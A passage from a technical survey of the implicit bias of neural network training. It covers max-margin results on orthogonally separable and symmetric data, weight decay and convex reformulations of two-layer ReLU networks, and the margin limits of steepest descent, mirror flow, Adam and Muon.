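With suitable data, a narrow network can also reach the global optimum. A dataset is orthogonally separable if any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have an inner product of at most zero. In *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, Phuong and Lampert (2021) studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on such data by gradient flow, starting from small initial weights with |a_j| = ‖w_j‖.

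Let w_+ be the shortest vector with w·x_i ≥ 1 on every positive example, and w_− the shortest with w·x_i ≥ 1 on every negative one. Their theorem says that, at every width m and with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), the network converges in direction to a function of the form

u max(0, w_+·x) − z max(0, w_−·x),

with u and z non-negative. It holds for almost all orthogonally separable datasets in which the examples closest to the boundary span the input space, separately for each class.

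The proof follows training from the beginning. Suppose a neuron has a positive output weight and is active on some positive example x. Every positive example moves the neuron's input weights in a direction that raises its response to x. Every negative example pushes those weights away from the negative example, which also raises the response to x or leaves it unchanged, so the neuron stays active on x. During early alignment, such neurons become active on all positive examples and inactive on all negative ones, and they stay that way. Neurons with negative output weights do the reverse or switch off. The network has then split into two linear networks, one per class, and the theorem on fully connected linear networks applies to each.

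The probability 1 − 2^(−m) covers only the event that at least one neuron survives. Even then, u or z may be zero, in which case the network never fits one of the classes. Each neuron joins a given class with probability at least 1/4, so both classes get a neuron with probability at least 1 − 2(3/4)^m. This bound is about 89% at width 10 and over 99% at width 20.

Lyu and colleagues later showed that the margin part of the result does not require following training at all. On orthogonally separable data, every KKT point of the ReLU network's max-margin problem is a global optimum. In any such point, a neuron with a positive output weight can draw only on positive examples, and the third KKT condition gives

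w_j/a_j = the sum of λ_i x_i over the positive examples,

which is the same vector for all these neurons. They therefore act as a single linear classifier that satisfies the KKT conditions of a convex problem. Once a network has fitted such data, Lyu and Li's theorem is enough to guarantee the largest margin. The two-neuron example escapes this conclusion because its inputs have the same label but an inner product of −15/16.

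Take the earlier linear example, with positive inputs (3, 0) and (1, 1), and add the negative input (−1, 0). The data are orthogonally separable, with w_+ = (1/2, 1/2) and w_− = (−1, 0). The best network computes

max(0, (x_1 + x_2)/2) − max(0, −x_1),

and its squared norm is 2(‖w_+‖ + ‖w_−‖), about 3.41. This network is not a linear classifier, although a linear one would fit the data.

Phuong and Lampert also trained a network of 100 neurons on 500 such examples in 20 dimensions, using stochastic gradient descent and small initial weights that did not meet the balance condition. The first-layer weight matrix ended with rank two, as the theorem predicts, and most neurons had a correlation above 0.9 with their max-margin direction. The weight matrices of a four-layer network with skip connections also ended with rank two, although no theorem covers that network. The data were very special,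 because Phuong and Lampert kept only Gaussian points that lay in one orthant or its opposite and met one more condition. A random point passes this filter with a probability of about one in a million.

### Neural collapse

In many trained classifiers, the outputs of the last hidden layer become almost identical for all examples of a class, and the last layer's weights line up with the class averages, a pattern called neural collapse. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proved that a version of it follows from the max-margin bias on orthogonally separable data, without any penalty on the weights.

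In their limit, the hidden outputs of all examples in a class point in the same direction but may differ in length. The directions of different classes are perpendicular, because ReLU outputs cannot be negative and each neuron responds to only one class. Their theorem also determines the constants u and z, which Phuong and Lampert left undetermined. Each class's share of the squared norm is proportional to ‖w_+‖ or ‖w_−‖, so the class that is harder to separate has the larger share. In the example with three inputs, the shares are 41% for the positive class and 59% for the negative class.

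For more than two classes, the theorem has stricter conditions. Each neuron must start out inclined towards one class, and the data must be well clustered. With ten classes and inputs of equal length, examples from the same class must have a cosine similarity above about 0.73. Min and colleagues believe that the clustering condition is unnecessary in practice.

### Symmetric data and three extra points

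The second special structure is symmetry, meaning that for every input x with label y, the data also contain −x with label −y. Lyu and colleagues studied linearly separable data of this kind, with leaky ReLU neurons that output z for positive z and sz for negative z, with s between 0 and 1.

On such data the best network is linear. Replacing each neuron (a, w) by the two neurons (a, w)/√2 and (−a, −w)/√2 keeps the squared norm the same and changes the output at x to (Φ(θ; x) − Φ(θ; −x))/2. The new margin on x is the average of the old margins on x and −x, so the smallest margin cannot fall. Each pair computes a(1 + s)(w·x)/2, which is linear in x.

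Not every KKT point is linear, though. Lyu and colleagues give an example for ordinary ReLUs with the positive inputs (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) and their mirror images. Three neurons form a KKT point with squared norm 2 + 2√2, about 4.83, while the linear classifier has squared norm 4. This dataset narrowly fails to be orthogonally separable, because (1, −1) and (1, 1) have inner product zero.

With small initial weights, gradient flow avoids such points. Symmetry makes the early force D the same for every neuron, whatever its activation pattern, so each neuron turns towards one direction or its opposite, depending on the sign of its output weight. The network then behaves like one with two neurons and converges to the best linear classifier. Under technical assumptions about the data and the uniqueness of the training path, gradient flow from small enough initial weights reaches the global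 maximum margin with probability 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) at any width m of at least 2. The remaining probability is the chance that all neurons turn in the same direction.

This result fails when we add the three extra points from the same paper. Let s = 1/2 and start with (1, 0), labelled +1, and (−1, 0), labelled −1. These data are symmetric, and the optimal network computes x_1, with squared norm 8/3. Now add (4, 0), (1/4, 1) and (1/4, −1), all labelled +1. The last two are the inputs of the two-neuron example with their coordinates swapped.

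While the weights are small, the force on a neuron is proportional to the sum of y_i x_i, with weight 1 for inputs on which the neuron is active and 1/2 for the others. The large input (4, 0) dominates this sum, so every neuron with a positive output weight becomes active on all four positive inputs. The sum is then (6, 0), and these neurons turn towards (1, 0). Neurons with negative output weights turn towards (−1, 0), where the sum is (3.75, 0), so they grow more slowly. By the time the first group has grown from size α to size 1, the second has reached only about α^0.375, which is 0.03 for α = 10⁻⁴ and 0.001 for α = 10⁻⁸.

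From a small enough start, the network therefore acts as a single leaky ReLU along (1, 0), which needs a squared norm of 8 to give the inputs (1/4, ±1) a margin of 1. But two neurons with products a_j w_j = (1, 5/4) and (1, −5/4) output 1 on these inputs and −1 on (−1, 0) with a squared norm of √41, about 6.40. Their decision boundary bends away from (1/4, ±1), so these inputs are 0.62 from it, compared with 0.25 from the single neuron's boundary.

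Adding the mirror images of the three new points makes the data symmetric again, and gradient flow then reaches the global optimum. Its decision boundary is the line x_1 = 0 with or without these mirror images, but that boundary is optimal only with them. The best squared norm rises to 32/3, about 10.7, because the mirror images rule out the bent boundary.

### Which conditions one can check

The conditions on the data are the easiest to check. Checking orthogonal separability takes one inner product for each pair of examples, and checking linear separability takes a linear program. Raw images usually aren't orthogonally separable, because when pixel values are never negative, two images from different classes meet the condition only if no pixel is positive in both. Subtracting the average image can help, and Min and colleagues report that simple real data then come close to meeting the condition.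 Any dataset can be made symmetric by adding −x with the opposite label for each example x, but the new labels are correct only if the true rule gives opposite answers at x and −x.

Practitioners control the initialization but cannot tell whether it is small enough, because these theorems give no numerical threshold. Getting the same classifier after retraining from smaller weights suggests that the original initialization was small enough but does not prove it. No finite training run can confirm the convergence that Chizat and Bach assume, because their assumption is about the limit of infinite training time.

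For two-layer networks, one can sometimes check the margin after training without any of these conditions. For any non-negative shares p_i that add up to 1, the maximum of H over all directions is an upper bound on the best normalized margin at any width. In the example with three extra points, giving the inputs (1/4, 1) and (1/4, −1) shares of 1/2 each makes the maximum of H equal to 5/32, so no network has a squared norm below 6.4. The trained network, at 8, is therefore at most 25% above the minimum, and the two-neuron alternative is almost exactly optimal. In two dimensions, one can find the maximum of H by searching around the circle. In high dimensions, the search is a non-convex problem, and if it misses the best direction, the resulting bound is too low and therefore worthless.

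## Weight decay: an explicit norm penalty and its global minimum

The margin theorems describe training on the loss alone, where a small norm is only a side effect. Most practitioners also penalize the norm directly, by running gradient descent on

ℒ(θ) + κ‖θ‖²,

where κ > 0 is the strength of the penalty. Each step of size η then shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − 2ηκ in addition to lowering the loss, hence the name weight decay. The penalty grows with the weights, so this objective has a global minimum at finite weights even for the logistic loss.

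### The regularization path

Each κ has its own global minimizers, and the directions of these minimizers form the regularization path as κ varies. If a homogeneous network can classify the data correctly, the norm of the minimizers goes to infinity as κ goes to zero, according to *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models* (2019). In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved for the logistic loss that the normalized margin of the minimizers approaches the largest possible value in the same limit, at any depth and width.

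The proof is short for the exponential loss. Let θ_κ be a global minimizer with norm R and normalized margin γ_κ, and let γ* be the largest normalized margin. Scale the best direction to norm R. The penalty is then the same for both, so the loss of θ_κ cannot be the larger one. The loss of θ_κ is at least e^(−γ_κ R^L), and that of its competitor is at most n e^(−γ* R^L). Therefore

γ_κ ≥ γ* − (ln n)/R^L,

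and the last term vanishes as R grows.

This argument compares global minimizers and does not involve training. In Vardi and colleagues' example with two ReLU neurons, weight decay does not change the outcome of training. The penalty shrinks the inactive neuron to zero and the other neuron still turns to (0, 1), so the normalized margin ends at 1/8 for every κ too small to drive the whole network to zero. The normalized margin of the global minimizers approaches √17/16, about 0.26, as κ → 0. A linear classifier has no such gap because its penalized loss is convex. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that, for linear classifiers, even gradient descent without a penalty follows this path.

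Wei and colleagues prove one result about training, for infinitely wide two-layer networks. They modify gradient flow so that it constantly replaces a tiny fraction of the neurons with new ones in random directions. Some neurons then always point in a direction that would lower the objective, and these grow exponentially. The modified flow comes within ε of the global minimum in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Chizat and Bach's 2018 theorem also allows a penalty but gives no convergence rate. Wei and colleagues' proof needs differentiable neurons, which excludes ReLU, and they left the finite-width case open.

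*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) studies smooth, finite-width networks in which one layer has more parameters than there are numbers to fit. Under further conditions, gradient descent with weight decay enters a neighbourhood of the weights that minimize ℒ. This result covers the fit to the data but not the norm, so it doesn't show that gradient descent reaches the much smaller set of weights that minimize ℒ + κ‖θ‖².

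### Computing the global minimum

For two-layer ReLU networks, one can find the penalized minimum without gradient descent by solving an equivalent convex problem, which Pilanci and Ergen (2020) derived in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*. Here the loss is the sum of squared errors, and by the norm identity for two-layer networks, the smallest penalty for given products u_j = a_j w_j is 2κ(‖u_1‖ + … + ‖u_m‖). Vardi and colleagues used the problem's convexity in these products near a single limit point, where the activation patterns are fixed, whereas Pilanci and Ergen included all the patterns in one problem.

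They list the N activation patterns that a neuron can have on the training inputs. Pattern k gets two vectors, v_k for neurons with positive output weights and z_k for neurons with negative ones. The prediction for example i is the sum of (v_k − z_k)·x_i over the patterns that are active on i. The program is to

minimize the squared errors + 2κ(‖v_1‖ + ‖z_1‖ + … + ‖v_N‖ + ‖z_N‖),

subject to linear constraints which ensure that every vector really has its assigned pattern. A non-zero v_k in the solution becomes a neuron with output weight √‖v_k‖ and input weights v_k/√‖v_k‖.

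The minimum equals that of the original problem if the network has enough neurons to represent the solution. At most n + 1 neurons are needed, according to *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022).

The number of patterns, N, limits the method. For n inputs in general position in d dimensions, N is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n−1, k) for k from 0 to d − 1. Fifty points in the plane have 100 patterns, but 100 points in ten dimensions have about 3.8 trillion. The running time is polynomial in n for fixed d and exponential in d. Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found another convex form, for infinite width, that is still NP-hard to solve, so convexity alone does not make a problem tractable. Their paper and *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial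 Time* (2024) both use relaxations, which are easier problems with approximately the same answer.

On small problems, though, one can compare trained networks with the true minimum. Pilanci and Ergen took the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with labels 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, and ran stochastic gradient descent ten times at each of the widths 8, 15 and 50. At small widths, runs got stuck above the minimum, and more runs reached it as the width increased. On 50 points in the plane with 50 neurons, most runs ended slightly above the minimum. Solving the convex program with 50 randomly selected patterns sometimes gave a better result than training.

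In *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Wang and Lacotte (2020) showed that a stationary point reached by stochastic gradient descent, even in a stuck run, is the global optimum of a smaller convex problem that contains only some of the activation patterns. In the two-neuron example, the trained network is the best network whose neurons are active on both inputs.

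One can also bound a trained network's distance from the minimum without solving the program. Choose numbers r_1, …, r_n such that, for every vector w of length 1, the sum of r_i max(0, w·x_i) lies between −κ and κ. Then no network of any width has an objective below

2(r_1 y_1 + … + r_n y_n) − (r_1² + … + r_n²).

At the global minimum, the errors y_i − Φ(θ; x_i) satisfy the condition and the bound is exact. For a trained network, one can shrink the errors until they satisfy the condition. In high dimensions, checking the condition for every w again requires a hard search.

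### Why the penalty makes the minimum harder to hit

Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, derive the exact sets of global minima for one-dimensional inputs and neurons without biases. Each neuron is then active either on the positive inputs or on the negative ones. Without a penalty, a global minimum must satisfy only two equations, one for the sum of a_j w_j over each kind of neuron. The solutions form a set of dimension 2m − 2 in the 2m-dimensional parameter space. The penalty adds the requirement |a_j| = |w_j| for every neuron, which lowers the dimension to m − 2.

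If κ is too large, the zero network is the only global minimum. On this data with the summed squared error, that happens once κ is at least the absolute value of the sum of x_i y_i, taken separately over the points on each side of the origin. In Eshima and Yamada's experiments, stochastic gradient descent collapsed to zero under strong penalties, but Adam did not.

For general inputs, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, measured how much harder the penalized minimum is to find. They divide the parameter space of a two-layer ReLU network into regions. Within a region, each neuron keeps its activation pattern and the sign of its output weight. The loss is the average squared error. Their first theorem states that if the width is at least a constant times

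min(n^d, 2^n) ln(n/ε),

then, for any κ > 0, all but a fraction ε of the regions contain a global minimum and no spurious local minimum. (A region here includes its boundary.) For the loss without a penalty, Karhadkar and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a width of order n/d is enough to make regions with spurious minima rare.

The proof uses the coupon collector problem, which asks how many random coupons one must draw to obtain a given set. Some global minimum has at most n + 1 non-zero neurons, each with a different combination of pattern and sign, and these combinations are the coupons. If a region has a neuron for each combination, it contains a global minimum, because one can place the optimal neurons there and set the rest to zero. Within the region, the problem is convex in the products, so any local minimum there is also global.

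Choosing a region uniformly at random means drawing one of q = 2N combinations independently for each neuron. The probability that m draws miss a given combination is at most e^(−m/q), so the probability that they miss at least one of the n + 1 is at most (n + 1)e^(−m/q). This is at most ε when m is at least q ln((n + 1)/ε). For ten examples in three dimensions, q is 184, and about 1,000 neurons are enough for 95% of the regions. For 100 examples in ten dimensions, the same formula gives about 58 trillion neurons.

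Boursier and colleagues tested this by drawing random regions and finding the lowest point of each with a convex solver. The inputs were Gaussian, a ten-neuron network generated the labels, and κ was 0.01. The share of regions with a global minimum approached 1 once the width exceeded q, and was small when the width was well below q. The share with a spurious minimum was close to zero above q, but reached about a tenth when the width was below q. In the other regions, the lowest point was on the boundary and not stationary, so training could continue into a neighbouring region.

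The theorem counts all regions equally, although a random initialization is more likely to land in a large one. The results were similar when the team instead chose regions by sampling Gaussian weights. With many more examples than dimensions, spurious minima became rare even in narrow networks. The team attributes this to the labels coming from a small network without noise.

### Orthogonal inputs

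For orthogonal inputs, a width of this order is necessary as well as sufficient. Boursier and colleagues show that any global minimum has one neuron active on all the inputs with positive labels and another active on all the inputs with negative labels. Of the loss terms, only example k's changes a neuron's response to x_k. If the neuron is off for x_k, this example gives it no gradient, and weight decay only moves its response towards zero. If it is on, it cannot switch off in finite time. Every neuron therefore keeps its initial activation pattern, so training can reach a global minimum only if both of the required neurons exist at initialization.

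Let n* be the larger of the numbers of positive and negative labels. If the direction of a neuron's initial input weights is uniformly random, it is active on all n* of these inputs with probability 2^(−n*). With m neurons, gradient flow therefore ends somewhere other than a global minimum with probability at least

1 − m·2^(−n*),

for any scale of initialization and any κ below a threshold that depends on the data. With 20 positive and 20 negative examples and a width of 1,000, this is about 99.9%. The true probability is higher still. Both neurons must be present, which has a chance of only about one in a million.

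Dana and colleagues showed that a width of order log n is enough to fit the same data without a penalty. But reaching the smallest norm takes exponentially many neurons.

Boursier and colleagues' theorem does not estimate how far the limit is from the minimum. For 20 orthogonal inputs of length 1 with label +1, the smallest squared norm that fits the data is 2√20, about 8.9, which uses one neuron for all 20 inputs. Among 1,000 random neurons, there is a 95% chance that at least one with a positive output weight is active on 16 or more of the inputs. That neuron could fit 16 inputs and a second neuron could fit the other four, for a squared norm of 2(√16 + √4) = 12. So the activation patterns at initialization usually allow a solution with a squared norm at most about a third above the minimum, though the theorem does not show that training finds it.

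### Small initial weights

Small initial weights can cause a failure however wide the network is. Boursier and colleagues prove this for data with as many examples as input dimensions, in three or more dimensions. The inputs are unit vectors close to certain fixed directions, all within 45° of a unit vector v, and the labels are y_i = v·x_i. A single neuron computing max(0, v·x) fits the data with squared norm 2. Several neurons can fit it with a slightly smaller squared norm, because a ReLU neuron can add to the output on one input while outputting zero on the others. For inputs exactly in the fixed directions, the smallest squared norm is about 1.98.

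If the initial scale α is small enough and κ is at most a constant times a small power of α, then with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m over the initialization, gradient flow converges to a function of the form max(0, u·x), with u close to v. The average squared error of this function is at most a constant times κ², but for every width of at least 2, the limiting network is not a global minimum of the penalized loss.

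The cause is early alignment. The penalty shrinks a neuron's weights without turning them, so it cannot stop the neurons from gathering around one direction while they are small. The surviving neurons then grow together until their sum is close to v, too fast for weak decay to have much effect. In the last phase, they align perfectly and the others shrink to zero. As in the two-neuron example, moving these neurons away from zero could lower the norm, so the limit is usually a saddle. It is a local minimum only if no neuron is zero.

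To see the effect of the initial scale, Boursier and colleagues trained networks of 100 neurons on data of this kind in five dimensions, with κ = 10⁻⁵ and up to 100 million epochs. They tracked the effective rank of the first-layer weights, which measures how many independent directions the neurons use.

With large initial weights, the network fitted the data after about 10³ epochs, but the effective rank stayed at its initial value of 5 until about 10⁷ epochs. The rank then fell, and training ended at the global minimum, with neurons in three directions. With small initial weights, the rank dropped within the first 10³ epochs, and all neurons with positive output weights ended in one direction, with squared norm close to 2. Intermediate scales gave mixed results. At α = 2⁻⁴, for example, two of five runs ended with neurons in two directions, and the other three runs ended with neurons in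 three.

The success of large initial weights here is consistent with the coupon argument. Five independent inputs allow 64 combinations of pattern and sign, fewer than the 100 neurons, and the global minimum needs only three of these combinations. But some combinations are much rarer than others, so a random start may miss one of the three. Boursier and colleagues think, but have not proved, that a large initialization leaves the neurons' patterns nearly random when the data is first fitted, so that the slow phase afterwards starts in a typical region.

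*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses that slow phase for inputs on a line. Training first fits the data quickly while the tangent kernel barely changes, leaving small errors that balance the pull of the penalty. Weight decay then shrinks the weights and with them the kernel, so larger errors are needed to balance the penalty. These errors also turn the neurons, and larger errors attract them more strongly towards a finite set of directions.

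Once the neurons' sizes have settled, neurons near the same attracting direction converge exponentially fast if this direction drifts slowly enough and the neurons' activation patterns no longer change. In a run with 200 neurons and four examples, the loss was lowest at epoch 447, the sizes settled around epoch 16,000, and the neurons formed tight groups by epoch 80,000. Xu and colleagues do not prove that these groups form the global minimum. On other targets, the networks ended with more directions than the target has.

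### What a larger norm costs

Boursier and colleagues suggest that solutions which miss the minimum may still generalize well, partly because they are simple. In the small-initialization example, the labels come from a single neuron, and training recovers that neuron almost exactly. The network with the smallest norm uses three neurons to imitate that neuron on the training data and differs from it on other inputs. However, the example favours the sparse solution by design. In the three-point example without a penalty, early alignment also produced a simple function, but it did not fit the data.

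They also expect that practical networks, far narrower than their theorem requires, end with a norm only slightly above the minimum. Wei and colleagues' results indicate why that might be enough for a useful bound on the error for new inputs. For two-layer networks, their bound is proportional to 1/(γ√n), where 1/γ is the squared norm of the weights after scaling the margin to 1. A squared norm one third above the minimum therefore makes the bound one third larger. For a solution like the one in the two-neuron example, where the ratio can be arbitrarily large, the bound may be too large to be useful.

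Minimizing a norm-penalized loss can require far fewer examples than lazy training. Wei and colleagues constructed data whose first two coordinates determine the label, while the other d − 2 are random signs. A network at the penalized global minimum learns the rule from a number of examples proportional to d, but classifiers based on the tangent kernel at initialization need on the order of d². In a separate experiment, they trained networks from large initial weights on 200 examples in 20 dimensions, labelled by a ten-neuron network. Runs with weight decay had larger margins and lower test error than runs without it. It is not known how close those margins came to the largest possible, and no theorem bounds the gap for networks of ordinary width.

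## Adam, Muon, large steps and networks that are not homogeneous

The margin theorems so far mostly concern gradient descent on homogeneous networks. People usually train large models with other optimizers, such as Adam and Muon, on networks with biases and skip connections. Recent theorems extend Lyu and Li's result to several of these cases. These theorems change the norm or the network in the max-margin problem, but still guarantee only a KKT point.

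### Steepest descent in other norms

Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of the same length, and different measures of length give different algorithms. Euclidean length gives gradient descent. If the length is the largest absolute entry of the step (the ℓ∞ norm), the best step moves every weight by the same amount, each in its own downhill direction, which is sign gradient descent. If the length is the sum of the absolute entries (the ℓ1 norm), the best step moves only the weight with the steepest slope, which is coordinate descent.

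*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended Lyu and Li's theorem to steepest descent in any norm, with infinitely small steps. The network must be homogeneous of degree L but may have kinks, and the loss must fall below the separability threshold at some time. After that time, the smoothed margin ln(1/ℒ)/‖θ‖^L never decreases, where ‖θ‖ is now the algorithm's norm. Every limit point of the direction θ/‖θ‖ is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem in that norm.

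Their proof that the margin rises does not need the split into radial and tangential motion. Let G be the fastest rate at which a move of unit speed can lower the loss. Steepest descent moves at speed G, so the loss falls at rate G². By Euler's identity, moving along θ itself lowers the loss at a rate of at least L ℒ ln(1/ℒ), and this rate cannot exceed G‖θ‖. Hence ln ln(1/ℒ) rises at a rate of at least

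G²/(ℒ ln(1/ℒ)) ≥ L G/‖θ‖.

The norm grows at a rate of at most G, so L ln‖θ‖ rises at a rate of at most L G/‖θ‖. The logarithm of the smoothed margin is the difference between the two logarithms, so the smoothed margin cannot fall.

Even for a linear classifier, the smallest weights with margin 1 depend on the norm. On the single input (1, 2) from the diagonal network example, the ℓ∞ solution is (1/3, 1/3), which differs from both the Euclidean and the ℓ1 solutions.

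Vardi and colleagues' two-neuron example shows that the limit can still be suboptimal under other norms. The inputs are (1, s) and (−1, s), and the first neuron starts along (0, 1). None of the three algorithms moves the inactive second neuron, so in each case the limit is a single neuron with w_1 = (0, c) and a_1 = c. The table compares its norm, at margin 1, with the smallest norm that two neurons can achieve.

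| Algorithm | Norm | Limit, s = 1/4 | Best, s = 1/4 | Limit, s = 0.01 | Best, s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean | 2.83 | 1.97 | 14.1 | 2.00 |
| Sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ | 2.00 | 0.89 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 20.0 | 4.00 |

At s = 1/4, the same limit is optimal for coordinate descent, as is the network that uses one neuron per input. The limit is not optimal for the other two algorithms.

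Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on labels from a sparse teacher network. After the networks had fitted the data, each algorithm increased the margin measured in its own norm and ended with a larger value of that margin than the other algorithms did. But a larger margin did not reliably mean better accuracy on new inputs. Networks trained with coordinate descent from the start often generalized well, while switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent after the data were fitted helped only slightly. They concluded that the early phase of training, which the theorem does not describe, matters more in this setting.

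### Mirror flow

Mirror flow changes the geometry in another way. It takes a convex function R of the weights and moves the gradient of R, instead of the weights, down the slope of the loss:

d∇R(θ)/dt = −∇ℒ(θ).

With R(θ) = ½‖θ‖² this is gradient flow. If R is instead the hyperbolic entropy, each weight moves at a speed equal to its slope times √(θ_j² + h²), where h is a constant, so large weights move faster than small ones with the same slope.

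Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that under mirror flow with potential R, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of a max-margin problem. The norm in that problem depends on how R behaves for very large weights. It is the ℓ1 norm when R is the hyperbolic entropy, and the ℓp norm when R is a sum of p-th powers of the weights plus a quadratic term, with p at least 2. They assume a homogeneous network, the exponential loss, separability and infinitely small steps without momentum.

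For a two-layer network with the hyperbolic entropy, the limiting problem amounts to minimizing the sum of √(|a_j| ‖w_j‖₁) over the neurons. This favours a few large neurons but also creates local optima, as in diagonal networks of depth 3. Giving an unused neuron tiny weights raises the norm in proportion to those weights but adds only their product to the output, so the neuron stays unused even if larger weights would help.

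The limit can also take too long to reach in practice. During training, the sum of the terms √(θ_j² + h²) plays the role of the norm. It resembles the ℓ1 norm only once it is large compared with hP, where P is the number of parameters. Since the output grows like ln t, this takes a time of order e^((hP)^L). For 1,000 parameters, h = 0.1 and L = 2, the time is of order e^10,000. Jacobs and Montúfar recommend taking h as small as 1/P.

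In their experiments, a student network with 100 neurons learned from a teacher with three. The hyperbolic entropy left only a few student neurons active, while p = 3 left many active. On CIFAR-10, an image classifier trained with the hyperbolic entropy had the best validation accuracy and lost the least of it when they removed its smallest weights. These results support the predicted preference for sparse or dense weights, but the experiments did not measure how far the networks were from the largest possible margin.

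### Adam and Muon with shrinking steps

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Each step moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times the step size. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, and Adam behaves like sign gradient descent. Muon keeps a running average of each weight matrix's gradient and sets every non-zero singular value of that average to 1 before each step. This is steepest descent, with momentum, in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of a matrix.

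Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, identified the limiting problem for both. Under their assumptions, the limiting direction is that of a KKT point of the max-margin problem with one of these norms:

- for Adam, the largest absolute weight;
- for Muon, the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices;
- for Muon on the matrices and Adam on the other weights, the larger of two numbers: the largest absolute value among the other weights, and the Muon norm times the ratio of Adam's base step size to Muon's.

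In the combined case, the step sizes themselves help to determine which network counts as optimal.

The network must be homogeneous and continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU but allows squared ReLU. The step size must shrink faster than t^(−(1 − 1/L)), but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. For L = 3, a step size proportional to 1/t qualifies. With such small steps, the gradient changes little within the memory of the running averages, so momentum has no effect in the limit. The theorem also assumes that the direction converges, which Ji and Telgarsky proved for gradient flow, and that its margin is positive.

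The theorem for Adam has two further conditions. The running average of squared gradients must decay no faster than the running average of gradients, as it does with the usual settings. Every weight must have a non-zero gradient at the start, which rules out neurons that are inactive on all the data.

The theorem for Muon allows inactive neurons, so the two-neuron example still works if the neurons are squared ReLUs. From the same start with s = 1/4, Muon only increases a_1 and the component of w_1 along (0, 1). Scaled to margin 1, the limit has norm 16^(1/3), about 2.52. The weights w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−1, 0) and a_1 = a_2 = 1 also give output 1 on both inputs, with a smaller norm of √2, about 1.41.

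Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images, with a step size proportional to t^(−0.8), until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. At the end of training, gradient descent had the largest Euclidean margin, Muon had the largest spectral margin, and Adam and a sign method with momentum had the largest ℓ∞ margins. The ordering was the same for ReLU and squared ReLU networks, and the direction of the weights was nearly constant over the second half of training. The proofs would extend to ReLU if the gradients of the network's outputs also converged after rescaling, but in the ReLU experiments they apparently did not.

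### When the limiting problem depends on the run

Practitioners often keep Adam's step size constant for long stretches or shrink it slowly. For this case, *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) found a different limit. It analyses a continuous-time version of Adam with a step size proportional to t^(−ρ), without the small constant that software adds to the denominator.

Each step multiplies the old average of squared gradients by β₂, usually 0.999, and adds a nonnegative term, so the average's square root can't fall below √β₂ times its previous value. If the gradient shrank faster than that for long, the ratio that sets the step would become tiny and training would slow down. When ρ is below 1 − 1/L, the loss therefore eventually shrinks by a factor of about √β₂ per step, whatever the step size. With β₂ = 0.999, the loss falls tenfold about every 4,600 steps.

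At this rate the outputs grow in proportion to t, so the weights grow like t^(1/L) and their speed is of order t^(1/L − 1). Dividing this speed by the step size shows that Adam's ratio shrinks like t^(1/L + ρ − 1). Up to constants, each new squared gradient, corrected for forgetting, is the square of this ratio. If ρ is below 1/2 − 1/L, the sum of these squares is finite, and the corrected average for each weight j converges to a finite number ω_j that depends on the whole history of that weight's gradients. A constant step size (ρ = 0) satisfies this condition whenever L is greater than 2.

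From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a fixed speed for each weight. Gronich and Vardi proved that every limit point of the direction is that of a KKT point of

minimize ½ (√ω_1 θ_1² + √ω_2 θ_2² + …) subject to y_i Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

The theorem covers homogeneous networks with kinks. It assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the normalized margin stays above some positive number.

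The weights √ω_j depend on the training run. Two runs with the same data, network and settings but different initializations generally have different ω_j, so they approach KKT points of different problems. Even a proof that one run reached the global optimum of its own problem would not let us rank the two runs, because length is measured differently in each problem.

A linear network with a single neuron in each hidden layer shows how much Adam can change the limit. Its output is b_1 ⋯ b_(L−1) (u·x). Once gradient flow has fitted the inputs (2, 1) and (100, 0), both with label +1, u always points along (2, 1) in the limit. In Adam's problem, u_j is proportional to x_j/√ω_j, where x = (2, 1) is the example on the margin. The input (100, 0) produces large gradients for u_1 early in training, and these still affect ω_1 long after that example has stopped mattering. If √ω_1 ends up 4 times as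 large as √ω_2, u points along (1, 2), and if it is 20 times as large, along (1, 10). Gronich and Vardi proved that, with suitable data, varying only the initial weights can produce a continuous range of limits.

So no fixed quantity can replace the norm for all runs. For this network, only constant functions of the weights have KKT points that always include Adam's limits. For linear networks of any width, the only convex functions with this property are constant, which rules out every squared norm. Between the two ranges of ρ, Adam is still biased towards the ℓ∞ norm if the gradient's direction converges to a limit with no zero entries.

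Gronich and Vardi compared five step-size schedules in experiments with three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images. The ℓ∞ margin was largest for ρ = 0.7, where the theory predicts an ℓ∞ bias, and was small and decreasing for constant and nearly constant step sizes. With a constant step size, they also took the ω_j from the end of one run and measured the corresponding margin in that run and four others. The margin was largest in the run that supplied the ω_j.

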